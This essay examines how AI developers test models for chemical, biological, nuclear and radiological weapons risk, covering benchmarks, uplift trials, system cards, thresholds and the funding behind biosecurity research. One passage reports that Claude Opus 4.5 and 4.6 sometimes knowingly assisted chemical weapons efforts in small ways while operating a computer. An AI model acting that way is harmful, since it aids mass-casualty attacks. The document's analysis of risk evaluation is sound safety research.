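By contrast, anyone can read how the main biology tests work. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They found that three public benchmarks, which are standard tests that a computer can mark, were especially widely used.

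SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that come up in virology laboratories, and its questions often include an image. They are meant to require tacit knowledge and to have answers that nobody could find by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The format may partly explain this low score, since a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list to get credit. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

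FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, made LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, planning experiments, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. Most of this is ordinary biology that isn't particularly dangerous.

The third exam is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the best-known public exam named for such weapons. It was designed to help researchers develop ways of making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. It has none on nuclear or radiological weapons, although nuclear weapons are the only kind that everyone who has used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" agrees it covers.

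Ho and Berg consider VCT considerably more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. To them, many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. The LAB-Bench questions about laboratory instructions use published procedures with errors inserted. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version, so it isn't obvious what catching the error proves.

### Epoch AI's criticism

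More broadly, Ho and Berg complain that high benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A low score is decent evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high-scoring model might be dangerous or might only be good at answering exam questions. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts on the public benchmarks, but about two years later they were close to full marks on most of them, with VCT the main exception.

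Ho and Berg had less to say about the other tests because the companies published so little about them. For one of its planning trials, Anthropic said that it would see "significant additional risk" if participants with Claude scored five times as much as those with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, so the Claude group would have needed 125%. Readers could not tell whether scores could go above 100% or the threshold was impossible to reach. Ho and Berg accept that some details would help attackers, but the maximum possible score is not obviously one of them.

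They also distrust the companies' incentives, since a worrying result means delay and extra safeguards. They would put more trust in outside testers such as SecureBio, RAND and the British and American government institutes. As far as they knew, four of the eight developers they looked at (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological testing.

The tests mostly didn't address the firmest sceptics' concerns. An exam can't show whether someone has steady hands or can get into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

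Ho and Berg also provide much of the case for the tests in the same article. They note that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. The tests cover a fair part of what an attacker would need to know. Laboratory trials are expensive and can mislead in either direction. They can make the work too easy by supplying the equipment, or too hard by ending after a few weeks and relying on volunteers with little motivation to finish. Since the tests couldn't rule out the danger, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

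This is a good defence of the precautions, but anyone who makes it concedes most of the criticism. A company can sensibly take precautions when the evidence fails to rule out a danger, as long as nobody mistakes that for evidence that the danger exists. The null result in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also gave the critics some support, although the models it tested are now old.

Developers have since moved to harder tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic keeps automated exams for known weapons and adds two tests for novel ones, which involve designing RNA sequences and making predictions about the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The card has a section on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. Even with the harder tests, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1,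 and treats Opus 5 as if it had.

### Do developers study what is easy to measure?

OpenAI will track a capability only if it is measurable. This rule is reasonable because a threshold commits the company to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and the company can't know when to act if it can't measure that level. OpenAI has also promised to keep working on tests for its Research Categories, so it isn't assuming that unmeasured capabilities are safe.

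OpenAI's criterion requires tests to measure abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". If Ho and Berg are right about the gap between exam scores and real attacks, the biology exams probably don't meet that standard on their own. They are best at showing that a weak model is harmless, and an unclassified nuclear exam could do that too. The advantage of biology is that a company can follow up a worrying score with an uplift trial, whereas the follow-up for nuclear weapons has to happen inside the government.

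Ease of measurement doesn't fully explain the pattern either. If developers tested whatever was easiest, there should be a fair number of radiological tests by now, since the secrecy that blocks nuclear tests mostly doesn't apply to them. Chemical tests should be common too, because WMDP offers 408 ready-made chemistry questions that a company could run on a new model at almost no cost.

The charge is more convincing within biology. There the companies could choose between cheap exams and expensive trials with people, and they mostly ran exams, even after the scores had stopped being informative. This is understandable, because a developer that releases a model every few weeks can't run an eight-week laboratory trial on each one. But since many of the published results come from repeating the same few exams, the amount of published biology testing is a poor guide to how well anyone understands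 the biological risk.

OpenAI also handles doubt about biological and nuclear risks inconsistently. When it couldn't rule out that ChatGPT agent had reached the High threshold in biology, it assumed that it had and added safeguards. OpenAI says it can't rule out much about nuclear weapons either, but it responded to that uncertainty by removing the threshold, which left it with fewer commitments. It does still train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons.

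OpenAI can defend the difference only with its other argument, about fissile material, which is much weaker when applied to states than to terrorists. States would also benefit most from the secret part of the knowledge, which outside testers cannot ask about.

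## Why chemical weapons are named with biological ones but tested less

OpenAI and Anthropic name both biological and chemical weapons in their thresholds, but nearly all the tests they publish under the joint heading concern biology. thezvi headed his discussion of the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". Secrecy doesn't explain the shortage of chemical tests, since most of chemistry is as public as virology.

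OpenAI uses biology tests as the indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because, according to a footnote, biological threats are the more severe. In the same footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon.

Biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, which is a good reason to test for them first. But a biology test doesn't measure how much a model could help with chemical weapons.

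### Chemistry in the system cards

OpenAI did some chemical testing early on. Its system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, describes a tester who connected the model to chemistry software and had it look for alternatives to a leukaemia drug, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound. So it is possible to test chemical abilities with a proxy task. But by 2026, all eight tests that OpenAI listed for GPT-Rosalind-6 under "Biological and Chemical" were biological.

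Anthropic's cards have moved slightly in the opposite direction, toward including chemical weapons. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a section on CBRN evaluations, but its threat models focused on biological risks. In February 2026, Anthropic published a table of results on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but everything listed in it is biological: a planning trial, questioning by biosecurity staff, two virology tests and part of LAB-Bench. Anthropic writes in the same report that evaluations show Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge". The claim about chemistry may well be true, but no test in the table supports it.

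For Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card, Anthropic had two specialists in chemical weapons defence probe the model, compared with more than a dozen experts in the biological exercise. It also ran two biological uplift trials and several automated biology tests, but no chemical equivalent of either. The card covers the chemical specialists' findings in one sentence, which says they mirrored the biology experts'.

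The two groups also used different standards of harm. The biologists explored events much worse than COVID-19, which killed at least 7 million people. The chemists explored events worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks, which Anthropic defined as more than 3,000 casualties. The lower standard for chemistry was sensible because hardly any chemical scenario could have met the biological one. But at the time, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so chemical weapons were unlikely ever to meet it, even though it named them.

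Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines it by whether a model can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon "with potential for catastrophic harm". The definition no longer includes the comparison with COVID-19, and a chemical weapon could now plausibly count.

Testing has changed less than the definition. Three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, but every automated test was still biological. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for relying on so few people. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although the company gave outsiders a version of the model to review for some other risks.

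Some evidence about chemical weapons comes from tests of how models behave. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer. The finding is worrying because it shows what the models were willing to do, but it isn't evidence of how good they were at chemistry.

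Reports of real misuse also provide little evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. It presents only the most notable and novel cases, so Anthropic may have left out chemical ones.

### The argument about repeated attacks

Anthropic explains more fully than OpenAI why it ranks chemical weapons second to biological ones. It expects that a chemical catastrophe would require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect the attackers along the way. It also says it will keep examining chemical threats.

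Suppose a catastrophe takes ten attacks, and the police have a 30% chance of catching the group after each one. The group has to escape nine times to carry out the tenth:

0.7⁹ ≈ 4%

With these invented numbers, the need to repeat the attack cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 25. With a contagious disease, one release can be enough, so the authorities don't get the same repeated chances to catch the attacker. But the calculation assumes that the attacks come one after another and that each gives investigators a useful lead.

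In Righetti's scenario, AI without safeguards adds 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics that individuals or small groups start. The deadliest chemical attack by terrorists in peacetime killed 14 people, so AI would have to cause roughly 860 more attacks like it each year to add as many deaths. If Righetti's figure were a hundred times too high, the number would fall to about nine. That would still be far more than the world has seen from terrorists, so biological weapons would still rank above chemical ones, though a much larger error could reverse the order.

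### Chemical weapons have killed more people

The case against giving chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones starts with their history of use. Chemical weapons killed around 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1988, Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with them and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. Steph Batalis counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

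Halabja counts against the argument about repeated attacks, because a single operation there killed enough people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic acknowledges that chemical weapons have done extreme damage but still considers the risk from biological weapons higher.

Governments carried out most of these attacks, though. Iraq had an air force and its own chemical weapons industry. Schneider and Lütkefend attributed about 98% of the Syrian attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. If a developer worries mainly about novices, the government attacks show how much harm the weapons can do but little about how much a chatbot would help a novice. The Islamic State's attacks are more relevant, but the group held territory and had far more people and money than the small groups in developers' threat models.

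Still, some non-state groups have managed to kill with chemical weapons, while biological terrorism has mostly failed. One group tried both.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, and the cult hoped to bring down the Japanese state. It was rich, and it recruited science graduates.

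Between 1990 and 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to release biological agents, but investigators have not confirmed any deaths from these attempts. In June 1994, it released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. It was trying to harm judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the cult. In March 1995, it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, hoping to disrupt a police raid that it expected within days. That attack killed 14 people and sent thousands to hospital.

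For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult and concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a terrorist group that wants to kill many people.

This is unusually good evidence for a single case. Comparisons between terrorist groups usually can't separate the difficulty of a weapon from the group's wealth and motives, but here the same leader paid for both programmes and wanted both to succeed. However, different people ran the two programmes, and the cult's chief chemist may have been better at his job than its chief biologist. Biology has also become much easier since the early 1990s, so one cult's results from that time can't establish how a group would fare today.

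Even if chemical weapons are easier to make, AI might still add more to the biological danger. Aum had already worked out how to kill people with chemical weapons, but it failed with biological ones partly because it lacked skill, and AI could make more of a difference there if a model could supply some of that skill. But few groups have the $60 million or so that Aum spent on its weapons. A model that let a much poorer group do what Aum did would also add to the chemical danger, and nobody has published an uplift trial that measures this.

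The death tolls fit the developers' ranking better than the case's reputation suggests. Even the subway attack's 14 deaths are well below the threshold of 50 in OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law. The attack might have killed many more people if the cult had not prepared it in a hurry.

The events between the two attacks support Anthropic's argument less well, because they show that investigators can miss the chances that repeated attacks give them. As the argument predicts, the cult needed more than one attack, and the first gave the authorities a warning. But the police initially suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims, and they were preparing to raid the cult when it struck Tokyo nine months later.

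### Thousands of toxic molecules

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons predates ChatGPT and came from drug-design software. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company whose model normally searches for molecules that might treat a disease without poisoning the patient. For a conference on threats from new technology, the researchers had it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

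The researchers didn't make or test any of the proposed molecules. Some may be less toxic than predicted, and others may be unstable or impossible to produce. Terrorists also may not need new molecules. Sarin dates from the 1930s, and Aum's difficulties were in making and releasing it.

An expert team trying to develop something new might gain more, because a list of candidates could save it months of work, although most of the work would remain. This makes the experiment more relevant to CB-2 and to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to the thresholds about novices.

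Urbina and colleagues used a specialised model, not a chatbot, but a language model that can operate other software could use such a model. Their study is therefore also relevant to how developers test language models. Anthropic's automated tests for novel weapons cover RNA and virus shells but include no comparable task for chemicals.

### Reasons to keep the pair together

Anthropic groups chemical and biological weapons together because it thinks knowledge speeds up the development of both. In the April card, Anthropic describes making and using either kind in almost the same words, as a series of steps that demand knowledge and skill and often go wrong. If that's right, the argument for taking AI-assisted biological attacks seriously also applies to chemical attacks, and the two differ only in severity.

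The laboratory skills overlap too. Chemists and biologists both have to measure accurately, avoid contamination and work out why a procedure failed. Someone who learned these skills in one field would learn the other faster. The overlap is far from complete, since biologists have to keep organisms alive and chemists have to control reactions between substances. A test about toxins could reasonably count towards both fields.

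Shared safeguards are probably the most practical reason for naming chemical weapons with biological ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises the same minimum protection at its chemical and biological thresholds, including classifiers, access controls, and security against model theft. A company that has built these systems for biology can extend them to chemistry with fairly little extra work. The classifiers still have to recognise different subjects, so the company needs to check them on each one separately. Anthropic blocks high-priority chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use and monitors for chemical risks.

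The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments later wrote separate treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, partly because they found it easier to agree on biological weapons. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the OPCW, which confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

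Governments watch biology less closely than chemistry, which gives developers another reason to put biology first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes this argument in the documents where they explain their ranking. It would justify more attention to biology, but not a joint score for the two.

### Whether a biology score can stand in for chemistry

A better model usually improves at most subjects together, so a biology score should be some guide to chemistry. WMDP offers a rough check because it tests both. When Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024, they reported scores for four models:

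| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64% | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75% | 55% |
| Yi-34B | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 65% |

The models rank in the same order on biology and chemistry, or nearly the same after rounding, so the biology scores alone would have predicted the chemistry ranking well. The lower chemistry scores may reflect harder questions rather than weaker ability in chemistry. These results offer limited support for OpenAI's shortcut because they come from only four old models and a multiple-choice exam.

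The same researchers also showed how relying on biology tests alone can fail. After they used a technique to make the model Zephyr "unlearn" hazardous biology and cybersecurity, its biology score fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its chemistry score stayed at 46%. A developer that looked only at the biology result would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing dangerous.

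Something similar could happen whenever a company removes biological knowledge from a model or trains one specially for chemistry. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse to answer, but this guards against a different problem, in which refusals hide knowledge the model has. Asking such a version more biology questions wouldn't measure its knowledge of chemistry.

Chemistry also involves several different abilities. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Chemistry*, Adrian Mirza and colleagues tested language models on more than 2,700 questions. The best models outperformed the best human chemists in the study on average, but struggled with some basic tasks. An evaluator who looks only at a model's overall chemistry score could therefore miss a strength or weakness that matters to an attacker.

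The expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 may reflect another difference. Anthropic asked experts to score the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a few leading specialists could give). Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2.

The chemists' median is therefore 3, a point above the biologists'. But if a fourth chemist had agreed with the sceptic, the median would have dropped to 1.5, below the biologists', so the results can't establish that the model was better at chemistry. Experts can disagree about as much as the scale allows, which is a reason to consult more than three.

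Anthropic's rules for the April exercise made unexpected chemical weapons ability hard to detect. Anthropic would have treated the results as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top score of 4. Only two of the experts were chemists, so even if both had given Mythos Preview a 4, at least one biologist would have had to do the same. Anthropic could still have acted on the chemists' comments, but it had no reason to under its rule.

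A missing chemistry test currently makes little difference at the High threshold for OpenAI's most capable models. The company already treats them as High because of biology, and it promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons at that level. Neither a high nor a low chemistry score would change the rating.

OpenAI also uses biology as the indicator for its upper threshold, Critical, and the substitution matters more there because this is the level at which it has promised to halt development. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new chemical weapon might meet the written definition of Critical without scoring unusually well on a biology test.

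It also matters for weaker models. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under lighter safeguards because it judged the model's capabilities limited. It had good evidence for this in biology, including a planning trial in which Sonnet 4 helped much less than Opus 4. The table contains no chemical evidence, so the decision relied on the assumption that a model weak in biology is also weak in chemistry.

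A developer could check that assumption with little effort. It could run WMDP's chemistry questions alongside its biology tests on several models of different strengths, including one with some of its biological knowledge removed, and publish both sets of scores. The results would show how often performance in the two subjects differs, though they wouldn't measure uplift.

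## Funders, expert networks and imitation as explanations

The developers' stated reasons explain the lack of nuclear tests fairly well, but they explain less about chemical and radiological testing. A company could run a few hundred chemistry questions for almost nothing, and a radiological test would require little secret information. Critics have suggested other explanations: wealthy donors set the agenda, companies copied one another, or fear of biological weapons is good for business.

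### How biology came first in 2023

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee that people might misuse AI on a grand scale within two to three years, in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology" (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had just spent six months studying biology with outside biosecurity experts. The study found that the models of the time could fill in some of the harder steps in making a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in the rest by 2025 or 2026.

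Amodei only suspected that similar misuse might be possible with chemical and nuclear weapons, which means Anthropic chose biology for its intensive study before it had comparable evidence about the other weapons. He also wanted testers to give top priority to the misuse of "radiological materials", alongside biology and cybersecurity, but little of Anthropic's published testing has covered radiological misuse.

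Anthropic published its first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It included rules about synthetic DNA, which CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, thought might surprise readers. The order also covered biological weapons in its sections on testing models, reporting by companies and reviewing federal data. It required the Department of Energy to develop tests for several kinds of threat, including nuclear ones, which left the testing of AI models for nuclear risks with the government.

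Both companies' frameworks still formally covered all four kinds of weapon, but biology already had a completed study, a group of willing experts and a place in federal policy.

### Who supplied the money and the experts

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is very concerned about global catastrophes.

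The table shows some of its grants. The figures for RAND and CSET come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and the other two from *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a critical review by the blogger 1a3orn.

| Recipient | Grants reported by late 2023 | Part in the debate about AI and biology |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | Advised Congress on AI |
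| RAND | $15.5 million, including $10 million for biosecurity | Advised on the 2023 executive order and ran an early planning trial |
| GovAI | At least $5 million | Published a paper on open models and, later, Righetti's risk estimates |
| SecureBio | About $1.4 million | Wrote the virology exam that several developers use |

Some of this money paid for work outside biology, and CSET's grants in particular funded work on many technologies. Open Philanthropy also paid the salaries of policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute.

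The funders and the companies had ties to each other. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In September 2023, Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and now runs RAND, joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee", and he has since left the trust. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

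The industry pays for biology research too. Anthropic helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues through the Frontier Model Forum, with the charity Sentinel Bio as a partner. OpenAI also lists the forum among the bodies whose feedback it uses when deciding which risks to track.

An AI company would have found fewer people free to advise it on nuclear weapons. Many who know how the weapons work are employed by governments and must keep that knowledge secret. Private funding for nuclear policy research was also becoming scarcer. The MacArthur Foundation, long a leading funder, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

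Even the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on both nuclear and biological dangers, has sometimes approached AI from the biological side. Its biology programme has followed AI since 2023 and wrote NTI's comment to the US government on the 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI later gave NTI a grant for a project on sharing information across borders about AI and biological threats.

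In 2023, policymakers in Washington who worried about AI and nuclear weapons worried mostly that an AI might launch one by itself. That April, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from ever allowing this. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a bomb does not measure that risk.

### Whether donors set the agenda

Open Philanthropy was already interested in biology in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, when it first funded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who worked there, told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) that her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic biological risks, explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy.

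The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant. It also said that it had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, which the foundation did not fund. Both accounts could be partly true, since an organisation can care about a subject for years and still describe it in the terms a donor prefers. But Connell's complaint is about biosecurity research in general, and it doesn't show that anyone told an AI company what to test.

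The poor quality of some early research is stronger evidence. 1a3orn checked the citations about biological risk in a GovAI paper on whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Several led back to the early planning exercise with untrained students, which had no comparison group using only the internet. A follow-up study also lacked one. Two of the exercise's authors worked for SecureBio.

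1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups, or might have wanted footnotes for a policy it already favoured. Readers who replied to the post agreed that the experiments were weak, but pointed out that GovAI's paper hadn't called for a ban on existing models. It had asked developers to assess the risks of a model and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. One of the follow-up study's researchers also accepted that it hadn't shown that existing open models increased the risk, but stood by its warning about future ones.

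Later results make it hard to believe that the funders simply paid for alarming conclusions. RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and the planning trial it ran that year found no significant benefit from chatbots. The laboratory trial funded by Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum also found no significant benefit on its main measure, and both trials' results were published.

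The change of government was another partial test of the network's influence. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but his AI Action Plan still told federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This suggests that the focus did not depend entirely on Biden's advisers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the screening requirement was one of its main recommendations. The network may therefore have kept some influence, or the new officials may have found the argument convincing.

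The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House's specialist biosecurity staff had since dwindled, and three former officials said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested mainly for biological risks, so pressure from the White House is unlikely to be why they continue.

The most believable version of the donor theory is that funding may have made biology the easiest place to start, without anyone intending to bias the result. Open Philanthropy helped to build a supply of people who could write biology exams, brief senators and run trials. When AI companies needed help in 2023, those people were available, and no similar group was ready to test models for radiological weapons risks.

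### Whether the companies copied one another

In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a risk, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But a company can adopt a rival's criteria and report formats without copying its choice of risks.

The order of events suggests that companies may also have copied one another's choice of weapons. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI dropped its nuclear and radiological thresholds in April 2025, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. However, eight weeks after Meta's framework came out, Anthropic had expanded its own by adding a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, so it is unlikely that it was following Meta.

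By July 2025, every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's review of a collection kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic calls this "striking—but not necessarily intuitive", since language models are generalists and companies could have prioritized many other threats. These mentions don't mean that every company put biology first.

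How much such agreement is worth depends on whether the companies reached it separately. Suppose ten companies all put biology first, and that a company thinking alone is twice as likely to do so if biology really is the greatest risk. If all ten decided independently, the odds that biology is the greatest risk rise by a factor of:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

If one company decided and the other nine copied it, the odds only double. The real case is somewhere between that and ten independent decisions, because the companies read one another's frameworks, belong to the same industry forum and hire from a small pool of biosecurity experts. So the unanimity Anthropic found is much weaker evidence than it looks.

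A company with little biological expertise might do better to copy a rival's threshold than to invent its own, and shared tests make models easier to compare. But copying can also spread omissions. If the first few companies had no good radiological test, later ones that relied on their frameworks might not notice that one was missing.

### Whether the focus serves commercial interests

The usual commercial argument is that AI rules would keep competitors out. In 2023, Politico quoted Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who feared that requiring licences for advanced AI would entrench a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". In 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused large AI companies of using Biden's government to advance an "anti-competitive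 agenda".

The argument applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to models they keep on their own servers, so restricting free alternatives could help them. There is also a real safety argument for restrictions, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model or filter what people do with it. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei warned that attackers might repurpose open-source models once the models were powerful enough.

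Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to charity. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported it.

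The dispute has continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were accusing AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. In late July, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing but not for a blanket ban on open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who also have interests at stake, argued for openness. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

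Commercial motives are a poor explanation for why companies chose biology, though they may well affect what companies say about regulation. Meta has long defended open weights, yet its framework also named biological weapons. OpenAI signed Huang's letter supporting open models and still tests mainly for biology. A company that only wanted to frighten lawmakers could have talked about nuclear terrorism, which is at least as frightening.

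Focusing on nuclear weapons would also have cost companies less. Very few customers need detailed help with nuclear weapon design, so a company could refuse such requests and lose almost no revenue. Biology safeguards, including Anthropic's filters, block paying researchers. OpenAI's safeguards seem to cost it something, since it reserves the right to relax them if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

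In June 2026, Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. Two DNA manufacturers also signed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Screening DNA orders does nothing to restrict open-weight models, so this lobbying doesn't fit the theory about shutting out rivals, though a cynic might say that the AI companies were passing the cost of safety to another industry.

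### Telling influence from agreement

The biosecurity experts' argument about contagion could still be right even if all of them had taken money from the same foundation. A Washington Examiner article critical of these funding ties concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny raised concerns about AI with the Senate in March 2023, a month before the first of Open Philanthropy's two grants to RAND that year. That counts against the idea that those grants changed his mind, though Open Philanthropy had been funding his earlier think tank since 2019.

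Shared funding is a reason to doubt how many independent opinions there are. It can also affect which questions anyone studies. If a foundation pays for ten honest biology studies and no radiological ones, every study may be sound, but readers will still get a distorted picture of the risks.

To separate influence from agreement, researchers could ask specialists with no ties to the funders or the companies to rank the four types of weapon before seeing anyone else's answer. If these specialists also put biology first, the donor theory would be much weaker. A little evidence of this kind already exists. 1a3orn, a strong critic of Open Philanthropy's research, accepts that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably refined uranium, not knowledge. But two biosecurity researchers told Politico in 2023 that they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would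 significantly raise biological risks. Both worked for organisations funded by groups linked to effective altruism, and they spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

Company records would also help explain why the tests focus on biological and chemical weapons. If OpenAI or Anthropic compared all four types of weapon before choosing its tests, it could publish the comparison with the dangerous details removed. If a company's records instead began with a list of available biology experts, that would suggest it chose its tests mainly for convenience.

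The most direct test would be for a funder to give radiation specialists the kind of support that SecureBio received, about $1.4 million, to write an unclassified exam and run a planning trial with an internet-only group. If the model added little, developers would have evidence for leaving radiological weapons out of testing, a decision they have so far defended mostly by argument. A large benefit would suggest that these weapons had dropped out of testing partly because nobody had funded the work.

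## Whether attention is well divided among the four weapons

A funder who pays for a radiological evaluation could spend the same money on a biological one. A rule for choosing the next evaluation helps in deciding which is better.

### A rule for choosing the next test

The next unit of effort, whether money or staff time, should go where it prevents the most expected harm. A test prevents nothing by itself. It has value only if some possible result would make the developer act differently, for example by adding a filter or delaying a release. That gives a simple formula:

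value = added harm × chance the test changes safeguards × share of harm then avoided ÷ cost

"Added harm" is the expected harm AI would add if the developer did not change its safeguards. All the numbers below are invented, and the units of harm and cost are arbitrary.

| Test | Added harm | Chance it changes safeguards | Share of harm avoided | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
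| Chemistry, using an existing exam | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear, classified | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Radiological, using a new exam | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.075 |
| Nuclear, unclassified | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |

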